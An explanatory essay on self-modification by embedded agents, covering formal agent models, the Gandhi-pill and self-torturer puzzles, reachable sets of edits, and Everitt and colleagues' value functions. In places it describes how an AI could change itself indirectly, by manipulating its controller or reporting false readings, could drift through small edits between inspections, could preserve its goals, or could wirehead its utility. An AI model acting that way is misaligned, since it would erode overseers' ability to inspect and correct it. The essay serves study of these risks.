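# Self-modification by embedded agents: how limited steps add up to large changes

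## Agents that are part of their environment

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes how it, or the system that replaces it, will act later. A program that rewrites its own source code is the obvious example, but a robot that drives off a ledge and damages its processor also fits the definition. The topic belongs to agent foundations, the formal study of what an agent is and how it ought to reason. Much of the concern about self-modification is that an agent able to change itself only slightly at a time may still, after enough changes, become something that its first version or its designers would have rejected.

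The usual mathematical model of an agent leaves out this possibility. It is still the place to start, because the models that include the possibility extend that model.

### The standard model

The model has two parts, an agent and an environment, which take turns. At each step, the agent sends an action *a* and the environment returns a percept *e*, in the notation of *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). For example, a robot that looks after one potted plant might have two actions, *water* and *wait*, and a soil sensor that returns one of two percepts, *moist* or *dry*. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's next action from its history. "Water at every step" is a policy, and so is "water whenever the last percept was dry".

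The agent also has a belief, ρ, which assigns a probability to each possible percept given the history and the next action. Say that the robot's belief puts the chance of a moist reading at 0.9 after watering and 0.2 after waiting, whatever happened earlier. The utility function, *u*, scores histories by how well they meet the agent's goal, and at each step the score lies between 0 and 1. For the robot it is 1 if the latest reading is moist and 0 if it is dry. (Reinforcement learning, in which the environment sends the agent a numerical reward, is the special case where utility equals the latest reward.)

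The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a moist reading counts 1 now, 0.9 one step later, 0.81 two steps later, and so on. The value of a policy is its expected discounted utility from a given point on. If a robot waters at every step, its expected utility is 0.9 per step before discounting, so the policy's value is 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …).

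That sum has a finite limit. Let S = 1 + γ + γ² + … . Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). No step yields more than 1, so no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ). For the robot this upper bound is 10, and watering at every step has a value of 9. Single actions can be compared in the same way. If the robot waits once and then always waters, it expects 0.2 now and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from later steps. The total is 8.3, which is 0.7 less than the value of watering at every step.

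Everitt and colleagues point out that what happens after the first t−1 steps can change the total by less than γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). Valued from the first step, everything after the tenth step is therefore worth at most about 3.5 of the robot's 10. But computing value afresh at step eleven restarts the discounting, so those same later steps are then worth up to 10.

### Alexei and Emmy

In this model, nothing the plant robot does can change the robot itself. It acts through one channel and receives percepts through another, and its policy lies outside the environment that its actions affect. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents dualistic in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his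 head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It assigns some probability to every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no environment it considers could contain it. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem* records Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot represent an outside event that alters its own computation.

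Emmy is an agent in the real world, so she is part of the environment she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant identify four complications that this creates.

Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. Alexei's game is a function from his button presses to pixels, so he can compare what different presses would yield. Emmy, however, is part of the world she acts on, and which action she takes is one more fact about that world. The world may even contain copies of her, whose choices match hers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments that the first one considers, so results about AIXI that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

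Emmy is also smaller than her world. Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit by defining an embedded agent as an automaton that the environment simulates, through its own dynamics, within a finite portion of its state. The environment therefore always has more capacity than the agent.

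Self-modification comes from the remaining complications. Emmy can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four complications as separate, and these are connected because having parts is what lets her improve herself. It also means she can damage herself or end up with parts that work against each other. The plant robot, for example, could damage itself by spilling the water it carries on its own circuit board.

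### Direct and indirect self-modification

An agent modifies itself directly when it edits its own code. The plant robot can do this if it has a maintenance port that it can write to. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, also list indirect means: an agent might manipulate its human controller, influence the development of a future AI system, or exploit its own bugs and the physical limits of its hardware. The robot could spill water on its board, report false readings until the gardener changes its settings, or sway the gardener's choice of the model that replaces it. The paper adds that even weak indirect means could have large effects if the agent has enough knowledge and time, so it is unsafe to conclude that a system cannot change itself merely because nobody gave it write access to its code.

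The definition of self-modification does not require intention. Everitt and colleagues include both a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, because both events change the agent's future policy. They do not cover changes that someone else makes to the agent, which Orseau and Ring address in their model of space-time embedded intelligence.

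The whisky-and-gold test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based test environments, is a very simple example of indirect self-modification. An agent walks across a grid towards a gold coin, which is worth 50 points and ends the episode. It can drink from a flask of whisky on the way for a small reward, but drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9. The agent then takes far longer to reach the gold. It drinks using the same controls as for any other move, and the right behaviour is to walk round the flask.

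The flask is a trap for an agent that rates its position by the best policy available from there. After a drink, the best policy is still to go straight to the gold, so the agent sees little harm in drinking. Drinking is harmful because the agent will no longer follow that policy. The test is still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of environments for agents built on language models.

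### Why ordinary learning does not count

In the framework of Everitt and colleagues, learning alone does not count as self-modification, even though a robot that learns acts differently later because of what it did earlier. This is because they define a policy as a function of the whole history. Suppose the plant robot tries each action ten times, then keeps to whichever has produced more moist readings. Its behaviour at step 25 depends on its experience, and two such robots in different soils will end up with different habits, but both follow the same function from histories to actions throughout. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, do not change the policy when they revise their table of which action to take in which state. Modifying the policy would mean changing the learning rule itself, for instance from "try each action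 ten times" to "never water again".

Koch (2026) draws the line elsewhere. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, he distinguishes a change in a system's state from a change in its organization, and he counts adjusting a network's parameters as a change of organization at the lowest of several levels. For Koch, this is self-modification only if the optimizer, the procedure that computes the adjustments, is part of the system rather than run by an outside trainer.

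The disagreement is shallower than it looks, because Everitt and colleagues include the learning procedure in the policy, while Koch looks at the rule in force at the moment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the same policy counts as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour an observer regards as meaningful. The convention of Everitt and colleagues is more convenient for proofs, but under it a robot can drift a long way from its early behaviour without a single self-modification, and a theorem about self-modification would not cover that drift.

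### Where the agent ends

All of this assumes that we can tell the agent from the rest of the world, which is easy for Alexei but may be impossible for Emmy. Tětek and colleagues concede that without a clear boundary between agent and environment, it is not formally clear, and perhaps not even definable, what counts as a self-modification.

Suppose the plant robot is changed so that it keeps its watering schedule on a whiteboard next to the pot. It reads the board through a camera every morning and occasionally wipes it and writes a new schedule. If the robot ends at its casing, writing on the board is an ordinary action, the schedule is a percept, and the policy "do what the board says" never changes. If the board is part of the robot's memory, writing a new schedule changes the policy. Further inspection of the robot or the board won't show which description is correct.

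The example is not especially contrived. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's case of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity, and they claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Demski and Garrabrant give a stranger case, in which two copies of Emmy run the same code and have had the same experiences. Emmy may think that she controls both copies' actions or only her own, depending on how she draws the line around "yourself".

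In one respect, the choice of boundary is only a matter of words. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that many learning algorithms behave in exactly the same way wherever an observer puts the boundary, so the choice doesn't affect whether the plant lives or dies. But the optimal value function generally differs from one boundary to another, and many published analyses rest on assumptions that hold for one boundary and fail for another in the same problem. The same must be true of guarantees about self-modification. A proof that the plant robot never alters its policy could be sound with the boundary at the casing, even if the robot rewrites its whiteboard every day.

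Koch advises choosing a boundary explicitly, stating it, and keeping it the same across examples. He adds that widening the boundary to include the trainer changes the object under study and gives the original system no new power over itself. The formal models follow this advice rather drastically, by keeping the dualistic set-up and adding special actions that select the agent's next policy. Tětek and colleagues defend this approach as a way to capture one aspect of embedded agency until the theory of embedded agents has better foundations.

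### Successors and future selves

The missing boundary also has effects over time. Demski and Garrabrant use "robust delegation" to name the problem an agent faces when it makes a more capable successor to pursue its goals. The first agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor is more intelligent, and the first agent needs some assurance that the successor will not use that intelligence for other ends. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organization that keeps to its purpose over the years.

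Demski and Garrabrant argue that only a dualist would see this as a special problem for agents that build other agents. Alexei is assumed to carry on from one moment to the next, and anything he builds is a separate object in the game. Emmy's future self is a physical system whose make-up depends on what happens today, and so is any machine she builds. Suppose the plant robot has a new control program. It can load the program into its own board, or load it into a second robot and switch itself off. Today's goal is moist soil, so the robot should judge both plans by whether the machine that holds the watering can tomorrow will keep the soil moist. To an embedded agent, the future self is "just another part of the environment", and keeping one's own goals is a case of building a successor that shares them.

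An agent therefore cannot take its own persistence for granted. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a quantilizer, an agent designed to be cautious, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options, say the best one per cent, instead of taking the very best. Such an agent has no special reason to keep this procedure when it improves itself or builds another agent, so the caution may last only one generation.

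An agent also can't decide whether to trust its successor by working out in advance everything the successor will do, because a successor that predictable would hardly be worth having. Someone driving to an unfamiliar city, for example, plans the route and leaves the individual steps to their future self. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust, in a future self whose exact choices one cannot foresee, Vingean reflection. Classical Bayesian decision theory handles it badly because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Attempts to base the trust on proof run into a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

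People feel a difference between changing themselves and making someone else. In a comment on *Robust Delegation* (2018), the post in which he and Demski first set out the argument, Garrabrant suggests this is because humans can change over time much more easily than they can clone themselves and alter the clone. That seems to explain the feeling, but there is still a practical difference, as *Embedded Agency* acknowledges. An agent that edits itself starts with a system that already has its goals, whereas one that builds a successor from scratch must first specify those goals, which it may not understand well enough to do.

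## How a series of small changes becomes a large one

When an agent edits itself, only the first edit is sure to start from a system that shares the original agent's goals. Each later edit starts from the version the previous one produced. Small departures from the original goals can therefore add up, even if every version chooses its edits carefully by its own standards.

### Gandhi and the pills

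In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he is a pacifist now and can see that people would die. The person then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would lower his reluctance to kill by only one per cent. Gandhi would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, and he could give the money to a charity that saves lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

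Suppose that each pill removes one per cent of whatever reluctance remains. After n pills, Gandhi has 0.99ⁿ of his original reluctance, which is 95.1 per cent after five pills and 90.4 per cent after ten. To find when half is gone, set 0.99ⁿ = 0.5. This gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, by which time he has earned 69 million dollars. About 229 pills leave a tenth of his reluctance and about 458 leave a hundredth, although it never quite reaches zero. (Alexander counts in percentage points of the original instead, so that ten pills leave exactly 90 per cent and a hundred leave nothing.)

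Gandhi might decide at the start that five pills are the most he can take and still be sure of acting as a pacifist. But by the time he decides about the sixth, he cares a little less about pacifism, and another small loss seems as harmless to him as the first one did. Alexander supposes that Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five per cent more murderous than he is at that moment. The original Gandhi would therefore stop at pill five, but after one pill he would stop at pill six, and after two at pill seven. Because his limit moves with each pill, he never stops, even though he never approves of taking more than five further pills.

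### Looking ahead and committing early

These Gandhis consider only the next few pills. If the original Gandhi foresees that his later selves will keep accepting pills, he expects the first one to lead to his becoming a rich murderer, so he refuses it for the same reason he refused the murder pill. Decision theorists call it sophisticated choice when an agent predicts what it will choose later and picks its best option given that prediction. Alexander finds the result odd because Gandhi gives up a million dollars to avoid a change that would hardly affect his behavior.

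The result changes again if the later selves also look ahead. Suppose that there are 100 pills, that one refusal ends the offers for good, and that each Gandhi will accept any outcome up to five pills beyond where he is. A Gandhi who has taken 95 pills will go on to 100, since that is five more. A Gandhi at 94 refuses, because he can see that one more pill leads to 100, which is six more. A Gandhi at 89 will therefore continue to 94 and stop there, but a Gandhi at 88 refuses. The same reasoning gives stopping points at 82, 76 and so on down to 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills, knowing that he will then refuse the fifth.

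Gandhi would take five pills if there were 101, and none if there were 102. Foresight stops the series here only because every version of Gandhi knows how many pills there are and reasons correctly about what the other versions would do. This reasoning works backward from the last pill, so it cannot start if there is no last pill. Such good foresight is an idealization, like those in the theory of perfectly rational agents.

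Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself before he takes any pills. He could swear an oath to take only five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a barrier a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can settle on an arbitrary point as a dividing line. Gandhi then collects five million dollars and keeps about 95 per cent of his reluctance. The timing matters because after five pills, Gandhi would prefer a fence at 90 per cent.

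The oath is weaker than the arrangement with the friend. It holds only while Gandhi cares about keeping his word, so a pill that reduced his respect for oaths along with his pacifism would weaken it. The friend's instructions do not depend on Gandhi's character, although the threat works only while he still wants his possessions. A stronger measure is to remove the later self's power to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Gandhi could similarly ask his friend to throw away the remaining pills.

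The same thing can happen without any pills. Alexander describes playing *Civilization* on a work night when he had planned to stop at midnight. At midnight he values the next ten minutes highly but hardly distinguishes between going to bed at 12:10 and at 12:20, so he allows himself ten more minutes. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he may still be playing at sunrise. This pattern, in which value falls steeply over the near future and then flattens out, is called hyperbolic discounting. The standard model excludes it by using a constant discount factor γ, which makes discounting exponential. Tětek and colleagues note that exponential discounting is the only time-invariant scheme that gives an agent consistent preferences over time. So an agent with a constant γ does not have Alexander's bedtime problem, but it could still have Gandhi's problem if an edit changed its utility function.

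A step can also weaken resistance to the next one without changing anybody's mind. In another of Alexander's examples, a country has 51 small religions, each with one per cent of the population, and the other 49 per cent are atheists who hate religion. The government proposes to ban one religion at a time, and the members of the others let it happen because they never liked that religion. After three bans, the remaining believers make up 48 per cent of the population, too few to stop the atheists from banning the rest. In an agent made of parts, an early edit could similarly remove the part that would have vetoed a later one.

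### The self-torturer

Gandhi's values change as he goes along, but an agent whose preferences stay fixed can also end up in a terrible state. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1000, and the man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or advance it by one, but he may never turn it back. He receives $10,000 for each advance.

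Each week, advancing looks like the obvious choice, since he gets $10,000 for a change he cannot feel. But settings that are far apart feel very different. If he keeps advancing, he will end up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

The man knows what lies ahead, because Quinn lets him try any settings he likes at the start of each week before the dial goes back to where it was. His preferences are also stable. The trouble, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that they are intransitive, meaning that they form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1000, but he also prefers 0 to 1000. If he only compares his present setting with the next one, he will never find a reason to stop, but he could find one by comparing the next setting with 0.

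Philosophers disagree about what he should do. Michael Bratman argues that a rational person would plan to stop at some moderate setting and keep to that plan, partly because he can foresee regretting it if he revised the plan each week. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he doesn't need a plan. They describe avoiding extreme pain as a vague project, in which no single step decides between success and failure. Someone who should be writing a memo can always surf the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but has to stop at some point. Stopping in good time is enough, even though stopping a second later would have been slightly better.

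This works for the self-torturer because at setting 400 he still wants to avoid agony, just as he did at setting 0, so he can stop at any time by acting on that goal. The pills gradually weaken the goal that would give Gandhi a reason to stop, and after 300 of them he may not regret taking them at all. Gandhi therefore has much more need of a commitment that holds whether or not he later agrees with it.

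### One bit at a time

In both stories, each step is limited, but the total change is not. This is easiest to see with computer programs, because we can count the possible versions.

The reachable set is the set of all versions an agent could become through some series of permitted steps. Suppose an agent's program is a string of n bits and the agent may flip one bit per step. It can turn the program into any other n-bit program in at most n steps by flipping the bits that differ, one after another. For example, 0110 becomes 1011 in three steps, by way of 1110 and 1010. The reachable set therefore contains all 2ⁿ programs, just as it would if the agent could rewrite the whole program at once.

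The set grows quickly. In one step, a 20-bit program can become any of 20 others. Within two steps it can become any of 210, within ten steps any of 616,665, and within twenty steps any of the 1,048,575 other programs of that length. (The length itself is a limit on the reachable set, since flipping bits never makes a program longer. Limits on capacity of this sort matter for agents that rewrite their own code.)

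The limit on each step does make large changes take time. A program that differs from the present one in 500 bits is at least 500 one-bit steps away. A one-kilobyte program has 8,192 bits, so at one flip per second an agent could turn it into any other program of the same size in under two hours and seventeen minutes. That delay would be much more useful to someone who checked the program every hour than to someone who checked it once a year.

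A small change to the program can also cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose one bit in the plant robot's program determines whether it waters the soil after a reading of *dry* or *moist*. Flipping that bit makes the robot water only soil that is already moist. A limit measured in bits therefore doesn't guarantee that even a single step is harmless.

### When a large change can happen

The bit-flipping agent shows that limiting each step does not by itself limit which versions an agent can eventually reach. It doesn't show that any particular agent will change much. Small changes add up to a large one only if the edits persist, a chain of permitted edits leads from the first version to the last, every version along the way still works, and each version makes the next edit.

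Small changes add up to a large one only if they persist. Suppose the plant robot flips ten bits of its program a day and the gardener reinstalls the original program every Sunday. The program then never differs from the original in more than 70 places, however many years this continues. But the gardener has to restore everything that affects the robot's behaviour. Reinstalling the program would not undo changes to the schedule on the robot's whiteboard, for example.

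There may also be no series of permitted edits that leads from one program to another. If three of the program's bits are read-only, the agent can never reach seven-eighths of all programs of that length, however many edits it makes.

The requirement that every version must work is more complicated, and evolutionary biology offers a good illustration of it. Salisbury had argued in 1969 that there are far more possible proteins than could ever have existed on Earth, so mutation would almost never produce a useful one. Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, replied with a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every intermediate must also be a word. (Lewis Carroll published a puzzle of this kind in 1879, as *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* recounts.) WORD can become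 GENE in four steps:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

The words stand for proteins, and changing a letter stands for replacing one amino acid, the unit that makes up proteins. The intermediates have to be words because natural selection usually eliminates a protein that doesn't work before a second mutation can repair it.

If WORE were not a word, the original path from WORD to GENE would be closed. The only other way to get from WORD to GORE in two changes is through GORD, which is not a word either. Going straight from WORD to GORE would mean changing both letters at once, which Maynard Smith considered too rare to be important in evolution. A player could still reach GENE by going from WORD to CORD, CORE, GORE, GONE and GENE, which takes one extra step. Losing an intermediate rules out every path that runs through it, but the destination is out of reach only if no other path exists.

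Some words have no path to the rest. Maynard Smith gives the pair ALSO and ALTO, which differ by one letter but connect to no other words. In an earlier essay, *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), he gave ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE as an isolated group of four. He suggested that there may be proteins like these, which would be useful to an organism but which evolution cannot produce.

### How many versions have to work

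Maynard Smith also gave a condition for most working versions to be connected. Let N be the number of neighbours a working version has, meaning versions one step away from it, and let *f* be the fraction of those neighbours that also work. If *f*N is greater than 1, each working version has on average more than one working neighbour, and the working versions form a large network. WORD has 100 neighbours, because each of its four letters can change to any of 25 others. At least ten of these are ordinary words (CORD, FORD, LORD, WARD, WOOD, WORE, WORK, WORM, WORN and WORT), so *f*N is at least 10. For a protein of 100 amino acids, Maynard Smith put N at about 1,000, so more than one neighbour in a thousand has to work to meet the condition.

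As Maynard Smith pointed out, a neighbour of a working protein is more likely to work than a protein chosen at random. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* calls this tendency genetic correlation. Because of it, working proteins can be connected to one another even if they are extremely rare, making up far less than one in a thousand of all possible proteins.

Even when *f*N is above 1, some working versions cannot be reached. An editor's note to the 1962 essay gives the unreachable share, *p*, as the solution below 1 of *p* = exp[(*p* − 1)*f*N]. This share is about 42 per cent when *f*N is 1.5, 20 per cent when it is 2, and 6 per cent when it is 3.

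In the word game, we can check how much of the space is connected. In *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*, Smerlak (2021) took a list of English words and found the largest set in which a player can get from any word to any other.

| Letters per word | Words in the list | Words in the largest connected set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 621 | 603 | 97% |
| 4 | 2,403 | 2,268 | 94% |
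| 5 | 4,753 | 3,598 | 76% |
| 6 | 7,763 | 3,353 | 43% |
| 7 | 10,926 | 2,081 | 19% |

The permitted step is the same in every row, but words make up a much smaller share of the possible strings as length increases. About one in 28 three-letter strings is a word on Smerlak's list, compared with about one in 735,000 seven-letter strings.

The table also qualifies the result for the bit-flipping agent, which could reach every program because nothing required the intermediate programs to run. If they must run and most would crash, a limit on the size of each step may confine the agent to a small part of the space. A larger step would let it out. *A percolation theory analysis of continuous functional paths in protein sequence space* illustrates this with a grid on which each protein has a 30 per cent chance of working. Single mutations do not connect opposite corners, but a path appears if one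 non-working protein is allowed between two working ones. On a grid where half the proteins work, single mutations are enough.

Real proteins may be better connected than long words. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* reports that chains of single changes, with a working protein at each step, can link proteins whose sequences have little in common. But this doesn't tell us much about computer programs, which may be more or less fragile than proteins, depending on how they are written.

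Agents can also make changes whose intermediate versions don't work. Evolution has only a rough parallel to this. Maynard Smith raised the possibility that one copy of a duplicated gene might pass through non-working forms while the other keeps doing its job. An agent with spare memory can do this deliberately. The plant robot could write a new control program into unused memory, one bit at a time, while the old program went on watering the plant. The new program might be useless until the last bit was in place, but the robot would not run it before then. Only the part of the agent that makes the next edit has to keep working. A large change in behaviour happens all at once, when the robot switches programs, even though it never wrote more than one bit at a time.

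### Whether the next step is taken

The reachable set contains everything an agent could become, but an agent follows only one path through it. For example, a three-bit program might flip one of its own bits at each step, with its current code determining which one. If 000 always flips its last bit and 001 always flips it back, an agent that starts at 000 will alternate between these two programs forever. The other six three-bit programs are also in the reachable set, since some series of single flips leads to each of them, but this agent will never become any of them.

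Smerlak found something similar in simulated evolution. Two four-step paths run through his network of words, one from WORD to GENE and one from OPUS to ARTS by way of ONUS, ANUS and ANTS. He ran simulations of 10,000 generations with a population of 1,000 and a ten per cent chance of mutation per generation. GENE almost always appeared, often by a different route from Maynard Smith's, but ARTS rarely did. In a large population, words with many well-connected neighbours leave more surviving descendants, so the population gathers in the dense centre of the network, away from the narrow path to ARTS. A population of 100 was more likely to reach ARTS than one of 1,000.

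So the existence of a path is weak evidence that an agent will follow it. Each version of Gandhi takes the next pill because that version finds the offer attractive. A commitment works by creating one version that keeps refusing, which is enough to prevent the later versions from ever existing, though they remain possible in principle.

### The conjecture about embedded agents

Tětek and colleagues suggest that whether self-modification is limited or unlimited may matter little in the long run. Their model assumes that an agent can make any modification at any time. They acknowledge that this is the worst case, but add that embedded agents in complex environments may be able to use a limited ability to achieve almost unlimited self-modification, for example over a longer time span. They later say they expect such agents to be able to modify themselves arbitrarily over a long time. Assuming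 the worst case is useful for safety arguments because a guarantee for unlimited agents would also cover limited ones.

They do not prove the conjecture but cite *Embedded Agency* for it, and they describe their expectations about the long run as intuitions that "call for further verification". They also leave for further research how extensive self-modification through the environment is and how strong any mechanisms against it are.

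The work they cite, which Demski and Garrabrant call an informal survey, supports only part of their argument. Emmy is made of parts, which is a good reason to think that an embedded agent can modify itself to some extent, but this doesn't establish how far a long series of modifications could take it.

The conjecture is true for the bit-flipping agent because every edit persists, every program is allowed as an intermediate step, and the agent can choose each flip. A complex environment may help a real agent meet these conditions. It might contain spare computers on which to assemble a successor, or people who can be persuaded to make an edit that the agent cannot make itself. More time allows more steps and may let the agent find another route when one is closed. But no amount of time will turn ALSO into GENE if the player may change only one letter at a time and every intermediate must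 be a word. The conjecture is plausible for agents with many routes open to them, but there is no general argument that all embedded agents have them.

Even if the conjecture is true, a limited agent is not equivalent to an unlimited one at every moment. The agent with the one-kilobyte program can eventually become any program of that size, but it can't do so in the next minute. This difference matters to anyone who plans to inspect or correct the agent in the meantime.

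### Limiting the step and limiting the reachable set

Limiting the size of each step does not necessarily limit the reachable set, and larger steps can make the reachable set smaller. Suppose an agent must flip exactly two bits at every step instead of one. Its steps are twice as large, but its reachable set is only half as large, because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s in the program is odd or even.

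Now suppose the agent goes back to flipping one bit at a time, but no version may differ from the original in more than two places. A 20-bit program can then become only 210 others, however long it runs. Gandhi's oath works the same way, because it limits the total number of pills he takes, counted from the first. Without the oath, he would judge each pill by how far it moved him from where he was at the time, so he would accept every pill in turn.

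A limit measured from the original requires an accurate record of the original. If the agent stores that record in memory it can edit, it can alter the record a little at a time, and the limit will move with the record. Gandhi does better to leave the matter to his friend, because the pills don't affect the friend. But the friend is also part of Gandhi's environment, and Gandhi may be able to persuade him.

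## A perfectly rational agent that can rewrite itself

Limits on editing would matter much less if an agent never wanted to change its goals. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A future self with different goals will act on those goals, but the present self judges the results by its current goals, which is why Gandhi refuses the murder pill. If the plant robot edited itself to prefer dry soil, it would stop watering and the soil would dry out. When deciding whether to make this edit, the robot still wants moist soil, so it rates the edit as about as bad as breaking its watering can.

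Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", a tendency that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. He also discusses some exceptions, systems that will want to modify their utility functions. Later researchers tried to work out formally which agents keep their goals.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's early paper *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011) describes agents modelled on AIXI that can rewrite their own code. Their environment can read the code but not change it. In the paper's Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent the highest possible payoff if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action, and an agent that maximizes reward accepts.

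Suppose the gardener offers to install a sprinkler that keeps the soil moist at every step, but only if the robot replaces its program with one that always waits. With γ = 0.9, watering at every step has a value of 9, while accepting the offer has a value of 10, the maximum for any policy. The robot therefore accepts and makes itself useless. It has not made a mistake, because it foresaw what it would become and judged the outcome by its present goal. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to keep its goal and its abilities only when keeping them is the best way to achieve that goal.

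Bill Hibbard proved a more reassuring result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), where he defined an agent with at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Other policies that do may be equally good, so an agent that picks among optimal policies at random could still modify itself. Hibbard dealt with such ties by assuming that the agent modifies itself only if it has a strict incentive to. Everitt and colleagues set out to remove that assumption.

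### Choosing the next policy

In their model, every action has two parts: a world action, such as *water* or *wait*, and the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. The robot might choose (*water*, *p*), where *p* names its current policy, and leave itself unchanged. Or it might choose (*water*, *q*) and let policy *q* make the next decision. The agent can switch to any named policy at any step, so there is no limit on the size of an edit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates what real agents can do.

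The model uses names because an action cannot contain just any policy. A policy must give an action for every possible history, and each action now includes a choice of policy, so there are always more policies than names. Suppose that every policy had a name. At the second step, a robot could look up the name it chose at the first, work out whether the policy with that name would water or wait, and do the opposite. This robot's policy differs from each named policy in at least one history, so the policy has no name after all.

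Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. They suggest naming policies with computer programs, written as strings of 0s and 1s, which an interpreter turns into behaviour. Some policies have no name, but this does not weaken their results, because they also prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

An agent might also change its goal instead of its policy. The second part of its action is then the utility function it will have at the next step, and its future self follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can still bring about any behaviour it could have chosen directly, even though its future self must act optimally for some utility function. This is because, in the standard model, any policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

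### Three ways to value the future

Whether the agent rewrites itself depends on how it calculates value. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, which differ in whether the agent evaluates the future using its present or future self's utility function, and in which self's policy it expects to determine its later actions.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and expects to keep following its present policy, even after replacing it. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it expects each future action to come from the policy it will have at that step.

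In symbols, let *u* be the utility function the agent has when it decides and *u′* the one that its action selects. Let π be the policy that it is evaluating and π′ the policy that its action selects. The value Q of an action is then an expectation, E, over the next percept:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[*u′* + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[*u* + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[*u* + γV(π′)]

V is the value of everything from the next step on. The ignorant and realistic agents use the same *u* throughout when calculating V, while the hedonistic agent switches to a new utility function whenever it expects its own to change.

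Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either player has just won. Its utility is the latest reward. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

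Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win. After the edit, every move would seem perfect to it, so suppose it types whatever it likes and averages only 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that it makes one last good move in the same step as the edit, which the model's two-part actions allow.

The hedonistic agent values playing on at 0.6 × 10 = 6. It values the edit at 10, because its future selves would score every step as 1, so it makes the edit. The ignorant agent values both options at 6, because it expects to keep playing well either way. The realistic agent foresees that it would play carelessly after the edit, and it judges that play by actual rewards. It expects 0.6 now and 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 0.9 from later steps. The total of 1.5 is less than the 6 it expects from playing on, so it leaves its utility function alone.

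| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy expected to act | Value of playing on | Value of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

### The theorems about hedonistic and ignorant agents

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues generalizes the hedonistic agent's choice. If *u′* is the utility function that always returns 1, a policy that selects *u′* at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever the agent does in the world. Such a policy scores 1 at every step, so it reaches the upper bound of 1/(1−γ).

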